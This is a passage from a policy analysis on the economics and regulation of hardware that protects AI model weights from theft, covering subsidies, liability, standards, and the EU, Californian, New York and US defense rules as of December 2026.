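cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

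A project therefore scores lower when more people are already working on it. This is sensible for deciding where a new donor's money should go, but it makes a low score ambiguous. Confidential computing's score may partly reflect how much chipmakers and cloud companies already spend on it, which would suggest that the market is working.

Gekker and colleagues expect private investment to take AI companies to RAND's SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two to three years. SL5, the highest level, would take at least five years and need government help. They conclude that companies will underfund SL5 because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the one before, and much of the benefit goes to society.

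This is the externality argument again, and it applies only to SL5, the highest level. The agenda treats the module as an SL5 measure, whereas confidential computing belongs to SL4, which the same authors expect private funding to achieve. Their conclusion therefore supports public money for tamper-resistant hardware much more than for confidential computing.

The workshop participants ranked the topics but didn't vote on that conclusion. Individual authors wrote the analysis of each topic. Three of the authors work for the red-teaming company Irregular, and two of those three own part of it. The paper discloses that Irregular could gain business from public-private partnerships for AI security, which the paper proposes as the solution for SL5. A fourth author co-founded a company that monitors AI agents. RAND told the paper's outside reviewers about these interests and asked them to look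 for bias. The disclosure doesn't identify confidential computing or the module as something Irregular sells, so the conflict of interest affects the proposed remedy more than the hardware rankings.

### Paying for the hardware

A subsidy is the simplest way to close the gap. If the government paid the developer slightly more than $20 million a year, the developer would buy the hardware. In practice, the government wouldn't know how much was enough, and the developer would have an incentive to ask for more. Developers that were going to buy the hardware anyway would also apply for the money.

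The government could pay for research instead. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a three-year public program, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype of the flexHEG enclosure and its guarantee processor. One of flexHEG's designers wrote the proposal, arguing that no company has the skills, money and incentives to build this alone, and that without the program companies would finish too late for the datacenters they are building over the next few years. An agency could fund competing teams, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA does, or a single non-profit could do the work in the open.

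Research funding lowers the cost of designing an enclosure but not the cost of using one. Spread over 100,000 accelerators, $30 million in research funding comes to $300 per chip. If the finished enclosure slows a $30,000 chip by 2%, the buyer still loses $600 per chip. IFP expects industry to take over once the prototype works, but the companies that wouldn't design an enclosure may not want to buy one either. A research program is therefore much more useful if the main obstacle is the missing design than if it is a lack of buyers.

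CNAS proposed "advance export market commitments", under which the US Department of Commerce would promise access to foreign markets to chipmakers that built specified security features into export-controlled chips. It might promise not to extend controls to new countries, or to approve more sales to lower-risk customers in China. The government would spend no money, and the incentive would go to the chipmaker, which otherwise gains little from preventing a theft. If slowing four million chips by 2% costs a chipmaker $2.4 billion, the chipmaker would accept that loss in return for a promise worth more in extra profit.

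CNAS's proposal to promise chipmakers export access in return for tamper protection would work only if they believed the promise and didn't expect to get access anyway. In 2025 the Trump administration let NVIDIA resume selling the H20 to China without requiring tamper protection. CNAS designed the proposal mainly to enforce export controls, the same purpose that made Chinese regulators suspicious of the H20. The most valuable weights are mostly in American datacenters, so the proposal would protect them only if chipmakers sold the same features in the United States.

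### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability would make the developer count other people's losses as its own, and it could change the developer's decision without making it pay for all of them. The protected hardware breaks even for the developer when a theft costs it $2.5 billion, so the developer would buy the hardware if it expected to pay slightly more than $500 million, or about 3%, of the $18 billion in harm to others. The $100 million enclosure reduces the risk of theft by only one percentage point, so the developer would have to expect to pay about 44% of that harm before buying it.

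Under a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 and American courts still use, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. In the example, the precaution costs $100 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent under this test. A developer also can't avoid liability by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs didn't carry radios. Unlike those radios, enclosures for accelerators aren't yet on sale, so a court is more likely to blame a developer for failing to use confidential computing, which is already available.

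Victims would have trouble winning such a case, because they would have to show that the attacker used this developer's stolen model and couldn't have done as much with a free one. Courts are also reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime. If the developer expects to lose only one case in a hundred, liability adds $180 million to the expected cost of a theft, well short of the $500 million needed.

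### Four ways to set a standard

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of getting AI developers to improve their security. The ratings below are theirs, and the last column applies each way to the invented example.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers | Effect on the developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High | Refusing brings fines or suspension |
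| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | Refusing means losing federal sales |
| Certificate run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | Refusing may put off some customers |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | Almost none, apart from free advice and testing |

A mandatory standard is the only one of the four that reliably solves the competition problem, because it applies to rivals too. Mitch and colleagues sketch a version in which Congress would give a Commerce Department agency power over developers of high-risk models. Those that used the most computing power in training would face the strictest rules. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, so a developer that refused the $100 million hardware would lose its $20 million advantage after two days. The agency could also stop it from training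 new models.

Such a standard must specify either the hardware or the result. A law that required confidential computing would be easy to check, but it might lock in products that researchers have already broken with $1,000 of equipment. A law that required developers to keep foreign agencies from copying their weights would let each developer find the cheapest method, which might be more guards. Lawmakers can't sensibly require an enclosure before someone makes one that works, although a law with a distant deadline would assure manufacturers of future customers.

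Procurement conditions affect only companies that want to sell to the government. A $200 million contract with a 10% profit margin earns $20 million, enough to close the gap for one year. The condition also has to cover every copy of the model, including those on the developer's internal systems, or a thief would take the weights from there. Mitch and colleagues note that federal agencies can already use leading models through approved cloud services, while the developer's internal systems don't have to meet all the same controls.

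An industry certificate could solve the competition problem if all the main rivals joined and customers avoided anyone who didn't. Mitch and colleagues doubt that an industry group would set demanding rules, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. No group of AI developers has the power over its members that the card networks had over shops. A certificate might still work for confidential computing, which developers can buy today and outsiders can check. It would be a poor way to start a market for enclosures, because every member would have to pay for something their customers haven't requested.

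### What did the law require in December 2026?

None of the main laws and commitments that apply to AI developers requires tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures around AI chips, and only the EU's code of practice clearly mentions confidential computing.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Protection of weights | Names confidential computing? | Names tamper-evident hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
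| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Lists specific security measures | Yes, "as appropriate" | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish their own practices and follow them | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | No | No |
| US defense procurement law | The Pentagon must write the detailed requirements | Physical and cyber security for AI that the Pentagon buys | Apparently not | Apparently not |
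| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines in December and January | Outside auditors and internal controls | Not in the announced deadlines | Not in the announced deadlines |

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could pose risks to society as a whole. It tells developers to prevent unauthorized access to weights in use by "implementing confidential computing as appropriate", with attested TEEs. It also tells them to keep encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, restrict entry to datacenters, and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorized people or devices. These inspections resemble those in RAND's SL5, but the code doesn't require inspectors to check seals.

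The words "as appropriate" leave developers a lot of discretion. The code is also voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The code's security commitments exempt a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible if stealing the weaker model would give a thief nothing new.

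Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. If skipping confidential computing created a 7% chance each year of the full fine, that developer should buy the hardware. The Commission does not appear to have issued a fine that shows how strictly it will interpret "as appropriate".

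California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a twentieth of the developer's $20 million gap. Because the framework is binding, a cautious developer has a reason to leave out commitments such as using confidential computing. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Developers might therefore never report a quiet theft by a foreign agency to the regulator, so the law does little to improve the poor records of past thefts.

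New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish similar plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it lets the developer choose the hardware.

The American defense authorization law for 2026 could eventually have more effect. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and add it to its contracting rules, according to Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The framework will cover physical security as well as cybersecurity, and will bind contractors that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds that the Pentagon must weigh its requirements' costs against their benefits. If the Pentagon counts the benefits to the whole country, it could justify an enclosure that no developer would buy for itself.

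A separate section requires a policy for all AI used in the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists counterfeit parts and unauthorized access among the risks the policy must address. Congress seems to have left the choice of hardware to the Pentagon.

One of the main channels for enforcing the new framework is partly on hold. Congress told the Pentagon to put the framework into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, through which defense contractors prove their security. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase on 13 July 2026, about four months before it was due to start. The article also reports that an executive order in June rejected licensing AI development as a security measure.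 A general American mandate for protected hardware therefore looks unlikely under the current administration.

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments instead. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This deadline implements an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. The auditors could become the outside inspectors that tamper-evident hardware needs, and NVIDIA makes most of the chips. But auditors can check seals only if a company has fitted them, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.
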